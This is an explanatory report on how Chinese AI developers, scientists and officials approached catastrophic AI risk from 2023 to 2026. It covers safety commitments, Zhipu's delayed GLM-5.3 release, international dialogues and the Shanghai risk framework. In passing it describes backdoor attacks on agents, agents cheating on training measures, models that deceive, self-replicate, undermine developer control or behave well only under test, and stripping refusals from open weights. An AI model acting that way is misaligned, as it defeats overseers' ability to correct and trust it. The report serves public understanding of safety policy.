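Most of China's main AI developers did at least some research on catastrophic risk from AI, and 17 Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, which no law enforces, in December 2024. Zhipu went furthest, since its chief executive also signed two international statements calling for limits on advanced AI. There is no public record of any of these companies asking Beijing for a law against catastrophic risk.

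In 2023, Chinese AI executives gave little sign of worrying about catastrophic risk, even when Robin Li of Baidu spoke publicly about preventing risk. The most useful survey of the period is Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which covers company reports as well as research papers. Concordia AI knew of no major report by a Chinese laboratory on frontier AI risks before Alibaba published one in December 2023.

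Alibaba and Tencent attended the first AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on catastrophic risks from AI that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The list of participants does not include Baidu or Zhipu. Attending did not commit companies to anything, because only governments signed the summit's declaration.

### Promises made in Seoul and in China

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that sign them promise to publish a safety framework explaining how they will evaluate and manage severe risks from their models. They should also report publicly on how they keep the promises and share with governments what they cannot publish. Zhipu signed at the summit. By early 2025 three Chinese companies had signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed by mid-2026.

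On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of promises, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Four central government departments oversee the alliance, an industry body that works closely with the think tank CAICT. Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and MiniMax signed, and ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek is on the English list as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. Baichuan and Moonshot, the start-up that makes the chatbot Kimi, did not sign.

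Each signatory promised to:

1. name a leader and set up teams or other structures for AI safety;
2. test models before releasing or updating them;
3. protect its data;
4. protect its software and hardware;
5. disclose its safety measures and its models' limitations;
6. carry out research on frontier safety.

The promise on testing prioritizes a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance. The text does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control comes up only in the last promise, which covers research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. A company could therefore keep all six promises without testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

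For this reason, China Media Project warns against reading the pledge as proof that Chinese companies now share Western worries about AI. The pledge is about *anquan*, and two of its six promises deal with the security of data and equipment. Concordia AI calls the pledge the Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety up to that time. That may be true, but there was little earlier collective action to compare it with. The Seoul text differs mainly in putting more emphasis on defining the level at which a risk becomes critical.

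CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The commitments came out again in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The new version adds a seventh, rather vague promise to take part in global dialogue on AI safety and improve public understanding of AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned at the same conference specifically about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

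It is not certain who signed the second time. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 commentary, says that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as signatories of the July 2025 text. The institute may have treated the reissue as an update of the document DeepSeek had signed in December, which would explain the discrepancy.

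AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A month later, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a table that listed Zhipu's safety framework as published and partly in operation. In the July 2026 edition, the institute instead said that Zhipu had no public framework. The later edition is more credible because its reviewers recommend that Zhipu publish one.

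Companies outside China have a mixed record too. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Seoul commitments but has not published a framework either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published one, but the Future of Life Institute finds that all four have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model nears a danger threshold. In the institute's overall ranking of nine companies, the three that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China, and Mistral.

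### Baidu

In April 2024, a year after Baidu objected to the April 2023 draft rules, its security team published an article on red-teaming. According to Concordia AI, the article mostly treated red-teaming as a way to meet China's content rules. It also covered more serious risks, discussing how testers had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 for disinformation, misalignment and biological misuse. Baidu's security staff therefore knew that a leading American developer tested for help with biological weapons, but this does not show that Baidu ran similar tests.

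By that month, Baidu and many other organisations, including Tencent, Ant Group, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had written or reviewed two international standards for testing generative AI. One of the standards has five tests for "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system has enough freedom to act that it could cause unintended consequences. This is a modest form of the loss-of-control problem, which Baidu worked on here in a technical document rather than in public argument.

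Baidu signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute does not grade Baidu, so there is no comparable outside judgement of its safety practices. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu president, has supported a minimum level of company spending or staffing for AI safety, but by then he was a dean at Tsinghua University and was not speaking for Baidu.

### Alibaba

Alibaba's December 2023 report came out a month after the Bletchley summit. Concordia AI says the report explored frontier safety and governance in some depth, including robustness, ways to embed human values in models, and watermarks for generated content. Watermarks mainly address fakes and misinformation. The work on values is more relevant to catastrophic risk, because a system that does not share its developers' aims may resist correction.

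Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy later worked directly on a form of loss of control. Once an AI system is better than people at a task, people can no longer reliably judge its work, and training it on their judgements may teach it the wrong thing. Researchers study this by letting a weak model supervise a strong one. In a January 2025 paper, which Concordia AI summarises, the Alibaba team had two strong models debate. The debate made the weak model a better supervisor, so its feedback was more useful for training the strong model. Using a group of weak models as supervisors helped further.

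That is serious research on a catastrophic risk, and Alibaba's researchers published it openly. But one paper from a research academy is poor evidence of how the company decides whether to release Qwen.

Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave its cloud division a D-minus, in part because it had published no safety framework. The reviewers liked that the Qwen team and the group's security team each handle part of the safety work, and that Alibaba discloses more than comparable companies about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. But they criticized Alibaba for leaving its plans for more powerful systems entirely to government guidance, which they said amounted to "complete passivity". They made the same criticism of Zhipu and DeepSeek.

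### Zhipu

Zhipu's technical work in early 2024 dealt with ordinary content harm. A paper on training ChatGLM with human feedback defined safety in terms of harmful, toxic or controversial text. Tang Jie, the company's chief scientist, said he was also working on "superalignment", which he described as making sure that AI follows human values and can reflect on itself. Concordia AI noted that Zhipu had not released any research papers on it as of May 2024.

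In March 2024 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in Beijing with Chinese and foreign scientists. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive people. The dialogues that produced the statement also recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, and asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and the Chinese ones in December.

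Zhipu has also answered questions that other Chinese companies ignored. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, it said that its latest flagship model was the same version that had gone through the final round of safety tests. This assurance is useful because further training after the tests can undo a safeguard, but it does not show what the tests covered. Zhipu also answered the 2026 survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

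In October 2025 Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported them. Zhang was the only chief executive to sign from the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. On this one measure, Zhang took a stronger public position than the American executives who had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

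### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu, under its international name Z.ai, said that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind only those two models on a test of writing working attacks.

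ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The article also says that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

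*GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's model card, calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says that it developed faster than the company expected. But Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, as Axios points out. The company must have expected some improvement, though it may have been surprised by how much, since the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting flaws.

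The delay was only two weeks, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws, with no end date for the restriction. Two weeks may be long enough for partners to repair some important software, but the delay does not prevent an attacker from downloading the model afterwards and training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

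Zhipu defends open models by arguing that they help people who protect computer systems as well as those who attack them. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gave this argument some independent support when it said it had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help. But in the week of the announcement, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. These two cases don't show whether defenders or attackers gain more from open models.

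The announcement was also good advertising, since customers could infer from a warning that a model is nearly too capable to release that it is very capable. Even so, Zhipu gave up two weeks in a competitive market and publicly explained why. The D-minus that the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu does not reflect this, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

### Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot

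Tencent followed Alibaba with its own report in January 2024. The report had a full chapter on aligning large models with human values and discussed OpenAI's research on supervising systems more capable than people. Researchers from Tencent's WeChat AI group worked with Peking University to study backdoors in AI agents, and successfully attacked agents that shop online or use software tools. Tencent signed the Chinese commitments at the end of 2024.

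ByteDance began by publishing research from its Responsible AI team on "unlearning", an attempt to remove dangerous or unwanted knowledge from a model after training. The Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement, put one of the team's papers on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. Concordia AI notes that staff in the United States did this work. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the Beijing statement of March 2024 in a personal capacity.

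ByteDance reorganised its safety work in 2026. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department, equal in rank to Seed, the unit that builds ByteDance's models. In October, Seed set up a department for alignment and preparedness. Its tasks include making AI agents safer and preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to an internal email described in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). The business magazine Caixin (2026) also attributed these aims to ByteDance.

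Seed wanted to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing power comparable to what the teams building its frontier models had, and said it would seek independent testing. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) calls the announcement a rare public disclosure for a major Chinese developer. In its recruitment post, Seed gave a commercial reason as well as a safety one, saying that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models on a large scale.

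The state-backed newspaper The Paper called Seed the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a standalone department of this kind. If that is right, it reflects poorly on how the 17 companies carried out their first promise of December 2024, which was to set up safety teams or other structures. They may still have kept it, because an existing security team or a committee could count. But one of the largest developers took almost two years to create a department with clear responsibility for catastrophic risks.

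DeepSeek said in the 2024 technical paper for its V2 model that its ultimate objective was alignment with human values. The paper reported no results on any safety benchmark. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 commitments, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. It has since become somewhat more open. In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's work to stop agents from cheating on the measures used to train them, and in November DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the outside tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

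Moonshot has the smallest public record on catastrophic risk of these companies, and it did not sign the 2024 commitments. But in late October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber uses of Kimi. Like Zhipu's delay, this restricts a product, which may matter more in practice than signing a general pledge.

### Whether any company asked for a law

None of the seven companies has publicly asked the Chinese government for a law aimed at catastrophic risk. The table lists what each did instead.

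| Company | Research on frontier risks | Public warning | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Article on red-teaming, mainly about content; work on testing standards | None known | Chinese, 2024 |
| Alibaba | 2023 report; paper on supervising stronger models | None known | Chinese, 2024 |
| Zhipu | Superalignment work announced by its chief scientist | Chief executive's signatures in 2024 and 2025; warning about GLM-5.3 | Seoul and Chinese, 2024 |
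| Tencent | 2024 report; study of attacks on agents | None known | Chinese, 2024 |
| ByteDance | Papers on unlearning; new department in 2026 | Head of research, in a personal capacity, 2024 | Chinese, 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Work on agents that cheat; outside tests in 2026 | None known | Chinese, 2024 |
| Moonshot | None known | None known | None known |

Zhang Peng is the hardest case to classify. He signed calls for mandatory registration of powerful models and for a ban on superintelligence. Both would need a government to impose them, so he was asking for state action on grounds of catastrophic risk. But both texts were international appeals, and there is no sign that Zhipu took either proposal to a Chinese ministry or made it company policy. His signatures are best counted as public warnings that come close to lobbying.

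The industry also had some contact with law-making through the China AI Industry Alliance. The alliance's working group on policy and law met in January 2024 to discuss the risks of artificial general intelligence. According to Concordia AI, the group also seems to have helped draft one of two model AI laws that Chinese legal scholars published around that time. Between them, the drafts included special oversight of large foundation models and a clause on aligning very advanced AI with human values. But the alliance answers to government departments as well as to its members, and there is no evidence that a particular company asked for these provisions.

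Other executives discussed how much companies should spend on safety. Ni Xingjun, a senior vice-president of Ant Group, said in December 2023 that nearly 20 percent of its technical staff for large models worked on ethics. Outsiders can't check the figure, but Ant employees led the writing of one of the 2024 testing standards, which gives it some support. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, was among several prominent figures who supported a minimum share of spending for safety, with suggestions ranging from 10 to 20 percent. Such a minimum could be voluntary, and Lee was not calling for the state to restrict what companies build.

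A company's public silence is still weak evidence about what its leaders believe or tell officials in private. The public learned the details of ByteDance's plans for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from a newspaper's account of an internal email. Other companies may have similar emails that have not become public.

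## How Chinese scientists took up catastrophic risk

A few leading Chinese researchers voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, and more did so after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, published a paper on the dangers of general AI with Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and others. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and systems with a will of their own that people cannot control. They wanted developers to constrain a system's basic values while it was still in the laboratory, a stage the Interim Measures later exempted.

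Gao classified the risks again in 2024 at a Shanghai forum hosted by Concordia AI, which reports that he divided them into built-in technical problems, dangers that come with technical progress, and ethical concerns. Before 2023, such risks had been too marginal for a dedicated session at either of China's two main AI conferences.

### Who signed the letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), covers propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so people could sign it for very different reasons.

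Chinese signatories of the open letter backed by Elon Musk raised different issues. Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, thought people had only a couple of years before AI outgrew them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Zhang Yizhe of the Nanjing University of Science and Technology did not agree with the whole letter, but he wanted big companies to coordinate their work better and worried about jobs. Alfonso Ngan, an engineer at the University of Hong Kong, talked about homework and exams.

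The extinction statement of May 2023 is better evidence of what its signatories believed, because it is a single sentence about extinction. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan and Zeng Yi among more than 370 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists several people from companies. The table sorts the known signatories who worked for institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, or for companies with business there. It leaves out scientists of Chinese origin at foreign universities.

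| Group | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Cai Hengjin (Wuhan University); Zhang Yizhe (Nanjing University of Science and Technology); Alfonso Ngan (University of Hong Kong) | Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan (Tsinghua University); Zhang Jianyi (Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute) |
| Heads of state-backed laboratories | None known | Zeng Yi (a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
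| Company executives | Zhao Yaxiong (Tricorder Observability); Chen Yongli (Edgenesis) | Alvin Wang Graylin (HTC's China president); Qin Hongwei (research director, SenseTime) |
| Other company staff | None known | Zhang Hongyi (research scientist, ByteDance) |

Zhao and Chen ran small start-ups, and HTC is a Taiwanese hardware maker. Qin is the only one in the table who held a senior post at a Chinese chatbot developer, and he was a research director, not a chief executive. Zhang Hongyi may have worked outside China, since ByteDance also employs researchers in the United States. Zeng is also a borderline case, because his laboratory belongs to the academy's Institute of Automation, which had a chatbot approved in the first round three months later, but he did not run the institute.

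Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, did not sign, but he cautioned against losing control of advanced AI in a speech in Beijing on 26 May that was mostly about the technology's benefits, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023). He was more direct there than in his speech in Qufu a month later.

Zeng's team also surveyed other people in China about the pause, using an anonymous online questionnaire that 566 people had completed by 4 April. About 33 percent supported some kind of pause, 31 percent opposed one and 30 percent thought it would not work. But 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model that serves society, as did 81 percent of those who worked on large models. The results are in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

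The respondents were not a random sample, and the question did not specify what the rules should prevent, so someone who wanted only content rules could have answered yes. Still, the survey result is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers' staff would have been hostile to binding rules.

### The Beijing conference and the Security Council

In June 2023, less than two weeks after the extinction statement, BAAI held a dedicated forum on AI safety and alignment at its annual conference. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke by video and asked Chinese researchers to help solve the problem, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke about machines becoming more intelligent than people. The forum brought the argument about catastrophic risk to Chinese researchers through a state-backed laboratory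 in their own country.

On 18 July Zeng Yi briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI, as an invited expert and not for the Chinese government. He said that current AI systems only seem intelligent and do not understand what they process, so people should not trust them with decisions. He saw a long-term risk of human extinction, because nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. He also asked for human control over AI-enabled weapons.

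### Five international dialogues

That October four scientists began a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They were Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao from China, Yoshua Bengio from Canada, and Stuart Russell from the United States. Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The four met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Each meeting ended with a joint statement.

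| Meeting | What the signatories asserted | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier development could endanger humanity | Registration of powerful models; a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethics |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Some abilities are too dangerous to allow | Red lines on self-copying, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception |
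| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good, and losing control could be catastrophic for everyone | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety from developers; independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some existing systems can already undermine their developers' control, and tend to | Safety assurance from developers; red lines that others can verify; research on AI that is safe by design |
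| London, 2026 | Unskilled attackers will soon have some of the hacking abilities of states | Protection of infrastructure; stronger safeguards on frontier models; better evaluations |

Over three years, the statements came to focus on more immediate dangers. Concordia AI points out that the earlier ones had mostly described future risks, whereas in Shanghai the signatories wrote about systems that already existed. In London they expected the new hacking abilities to reach such attackers within a year, with biological misuse soon after. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The choice of subject may have been partly tactical, since Beijing and Washington can both fear a criminal gang with a powerful model without accusing each other.

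Chinese officials attended the Beijing meeting. Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* takes this as a sign of tacit government support. Their attendance shows at least that the organisers did not have to hide the subject from the state, but it is weak evidence that the officials agreed with the red lines.

Some of the ideas came from China. In July 2024, two months before Venice, a paper by several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good. The Venice signatories then used the same concept. The paper's lead drafter was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy, who signed two of the first three statements, as Singer and colleagues note.

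The meetings also drew people who had not signed the 2023 letters. Huang Tiejun, by then chairman of BAAI, signed in Beijing, along with the chief executive of Zhipu. The Shanghai signatories included researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, among the first signatories of that separate appeal for international red lines.

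Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng are also named as contributors to the main scientific assessment of the risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs.

### What the scientists disagree about

Yao gives the starkest warnings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. If they did nothing, he said, "we are going to be eliminated". He thought this could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

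Zeng also takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he rates today's systems much lower than Yao does. He argues that chatbots are dangerous now mainly because people trust a tool that doesn't understand anything, and that later systems that do understand would be more dangerous. Testing the largest current models is urgent if Yao is right that the new species is already taking shape. But if Zeng is right, a clean result on those tests would reveal little about the later systems that matter most.

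Zhang Ya-Qin used to be Baidu's president, so he knows the companies better than the other signatories do, and his proposals are practical. He has suggested registering AI agents and robots to a person or company legally responsible for them, much as a car is registered to its owner, and he supports a minimum level of spending on safety. Registration would help the police find whoever launched a harmful agent, but it would do little about a model that nobody can stop.

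Xue writes more about why governments would cooperate than about how the technology could fail. In Euronews (2025) he compared AI with nuclear accidents, which governments do not want even in rival countries. The argument works best for accidents and loss of control, where the damage might cross borders, and less well for a cyberattack that harms only a rival.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which both builds and tests large models. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which AI capability and safety should improve equally, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. Yellow lines serve as warnings to developers, and red lines mark where they should stop. In 2025 he added a five-level scale. At the fourth level, a system would outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields and should be able to reflect on its own behaviour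 and correct it.

The law suits a laboratory that wants to keep building, because it allows capability to keep rising as long as safety keeps up. Its weakness is that safety has no agreed unit of measurement, and a system that behaves well only during tests would appear safer on the graph than it is. Yao and the other signatories of the Shanghai statement would instead require developers to show that a system is safe.

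People in the same circle disagree about openly released models. Bengio has warned that releasing the weights of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, disagreed with him in a newspaper article in February 2025. She accepted that open models are easier to misuse but argued that their problems are easier to find. Both signed the Shanghai statement five months later. Fu's view also suits China, whose leading developers release many of their models openly.

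### Experts who doubt the danger

Many Chinese experts never accepted the argument. Some respondents to the 2023 survey thought that large models were overrated and that fear of them was meaningless. Others called the proposed pause a show. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, also dismissed the call for a pause.

CAICT's doubts are the best documented. It ranks loss of control low because it judges the event to be some way off, and Yao could agree with that while still wanting to prepare now. Nor does CAICT doubt every catastrophic risk, since its head, Yu Xiaohui, gave the July 2025 warning about weapons of mass destruction.

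Another objection is that talk of extinction is a Western preoccupation, or a Western tactic. After researchers at the US company Anthropic warned of extinction in September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

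The suspicion is understandable, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and a general slowdown would preserve the American lead. But it applies to the motives of only some of the people giving the warnings. Yao and Zeng, who have no interest in holding China back, give the same warnings.

### How fast the research grew

Technical work on these risks grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over seven months of 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the next six months. By April 2026 the monthly count had reached 57.

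Concordia AI counts only papers and preprints that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and are about large models or AI for scientific research. It excludes work on smaller models, even safety work. AI research of every kind was growing in these years, so the figures cannot show whether safety's share of it rose.

The number of leading groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 only because Concordia AI raised its standard. A group now needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three such papers. Most of the 11 were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Eight had a senior researcher with a major conference award or nomination, or a high citation ranking. Those honours were for earlier work and are only a rough guide to the quality of the safety research.

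Alignment was the most popular subject. In autumn 2023 Chinese groups published three long surveys of alignment and evaluation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Tests of dangerous behaviour soon followed. The Shanghai laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation, and researchers at Tianjin University built a test for power-seeking. Both rely mainly on a model's answers to questions, so they can miss what it would do with tools. Few groups tried to explain what happens inside frontier models, which is a serious gap if a model might hide its aims.

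### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. It is a guideline for developers, with no legal force. A developer who follows it would:

1. identify the severe risks that a model could create;
2. set two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for an intolerable outcome;
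3. analyse where the model would run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible;
4. test the model and place it in a green, yellow or red zone;
5. add protections to match, from routine measures in the green zone to suspending development or release in the red;
6. assign responsibility for these decisions and keep the framework up to date.

The risks include cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation of people. Four others are more closely related to loss of control: AI research without human supervision, deliberate deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. None of the 31 risks in the CAC's filing standards covers any of these four.

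The laboratory applied the framework to 18 leading models, and none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in it for deception or self-replication. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. No model reached the yellow zone for cyberattack, but that result was out of date by the time Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 thirteen months later.

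The Shanghai laboratory's framework gave Chinese companies a template in their own language, from an institution the state trusts. A year later neither Alibaba nor Zhipu had a public framework, so the lack of a domestic template can't be the main reason they had none. The laboratory also assesses its own models under the framework, and nobody outside can compel it to suspend a model.

### How a senior scientist reaches officials

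Academics are among the main people who spread policy ideas in China, and they often advise senior party leaders. Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua University as the centre of this academic network for AI safety. University presidents are generally party officials, so Tsinghua professors work at an institution the party supervises.

Expert committees are the most visible channel. Xue chaired the committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology that published the 2021 ethical norms, which require human control over AI. He also advises the State Council. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Zhou more recently became chair of a standards working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, two national computer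 security bodies, and a research institute of the police ministry. In this group, Zhou can propose a test of dangerous capabilities to people who could help write it into a standard.

Scientists can also reach policymakers through membership of a national academy. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering advise the government, and an academician can make a recommendation under the academy's name. Gao's 2021 paper appeared in the engineering academy's journal, whose readers include the people who plan state research.

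Scientists and their institutes also write short internal reports that only officials see. A leader who finds one useful may write a comment on it, and the responsible ministry is then expected to respond. This may be the most effective channel for an unwelcome warning because it embarrasses nobody in public, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to study.

Very few scientists lecture to the Politburo at its study sessions. Gao gave the lecture on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the next one in April 2025.

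Scientists' personal standing also helps their ideas reach officials. Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter. In July 2025, Yao joined Hinton at a meeting with Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. At the World AI Conference that month, an official from a centre under the planning commission cited Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

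China Media Project argues that the party's political goals seriously constrain individual scientists. An adviser who publicly attacked government policy could expect to lose the post. Scientists therefore tend to give warnings that fit official priorities. They call for international cooperation, research funding and human control of AI, and they rarely criticise a Chinese ministry or company by name.

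Chinese scientists may be blunter in private. In July, three months after his April lecture to the Politburo, Zheng warned in public that once AI systems direct their own training, they could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". These were his first public comments on the subject. The party does not publish the text of these lectures, so it is unknown whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

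## How catastrophic risk entered Chinese government documents, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the Politburo mentioned the risks of AI in one short clause of a statement about the economy. By September 2026 the standards committee TC260 was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and President Xi Jinping had said at the White House that people must keep control of AI. Most of the documents in between are party statements, diplomatic texts or voluntary guidance, and none requires a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities.

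### Statements by the party and the government, 2023 to 2025

In its statement of 28 April 2023, the Politburo asked officials to prevent risks but did not name any. Such statements do not bind companies directly, but ministries treat them as instructions.

In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for other governments to support. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, quotes the Initiative's call to guard against risk and to keep improving the *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. Apart from fairness, this wording is the party's older formula, which mostly concerned national security. But the Initiative also asks developers to make sure AI always remains under human control. That phrase attracted a lot of attention when Xi used it in 2026, almost three years later.

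On 1 November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. China's signature is good evidence that Beijing could accept the idea of catastrophic risk in 2023. Because the declaration is not binding and was a joint text for a British summit, the signature is weak evidence that Beijing planned to act on that risk.

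The Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for several years, decided in July 2024 to set up a system to oversee AI *anquan*. This decision mattered more inside China than the diplomatic texts because ministries have to carry it out. Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. According to *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, those materials stress forward-looking prevention and treat AI safety, like cybersecurity, as a matter of public safety and national security. Catastrophes need to be prevented in advance, but censors also act in advance, so the materials don't make clear which dangers the party had in mind.

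According to Concordia AI, one of China's seven most senior officials warned early in 2025 against unchecked global competition in AI. At the Politburo's study session that April, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The published summary does not specify what sort of emergency he meant.

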